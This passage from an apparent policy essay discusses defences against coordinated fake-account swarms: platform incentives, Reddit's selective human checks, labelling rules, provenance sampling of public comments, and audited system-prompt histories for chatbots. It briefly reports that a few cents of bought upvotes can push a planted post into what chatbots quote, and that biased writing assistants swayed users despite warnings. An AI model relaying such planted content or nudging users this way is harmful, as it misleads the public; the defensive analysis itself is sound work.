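Platforms have mixed incentives to adopt such checks, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it suspects an account, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). This spares most users an identity check but misses convincing fakes. The article puts the price of an upvote at two cents and estimates that 40 cents' worth could lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Schroeder and colleagues would therefore also make manipulation less profitable, for instance by denying advertising revenue to swarm content and giving less weight to fake engagement in rankings.

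Disclosure rules intrude less on ordinary users' privacy. Honest companies and campaigns will comply with a law that requires them to label automated accounts, but operators who depend on deception will not. Labels may also fail to undo an influence even when people recognise it, since warnings did not protect users of biased writing assistants.

Provenance records, which document where a text or an account came from, are more useful when an institution controls the whole process. A public body could record which campaign platform submitted each comment and then contact a random sample of the named authors. If 10% of 20,000 comments were false, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. Officials would need replies from the people sampled, but nobody would have to publish a name or pass an identity check. Chatbot companies could publish a dated history of every change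 to the system prompt and let an outside auditor confirm that it matches the version in use. This would not reduce the public's anonymity, because only the company would have to disclose anything.
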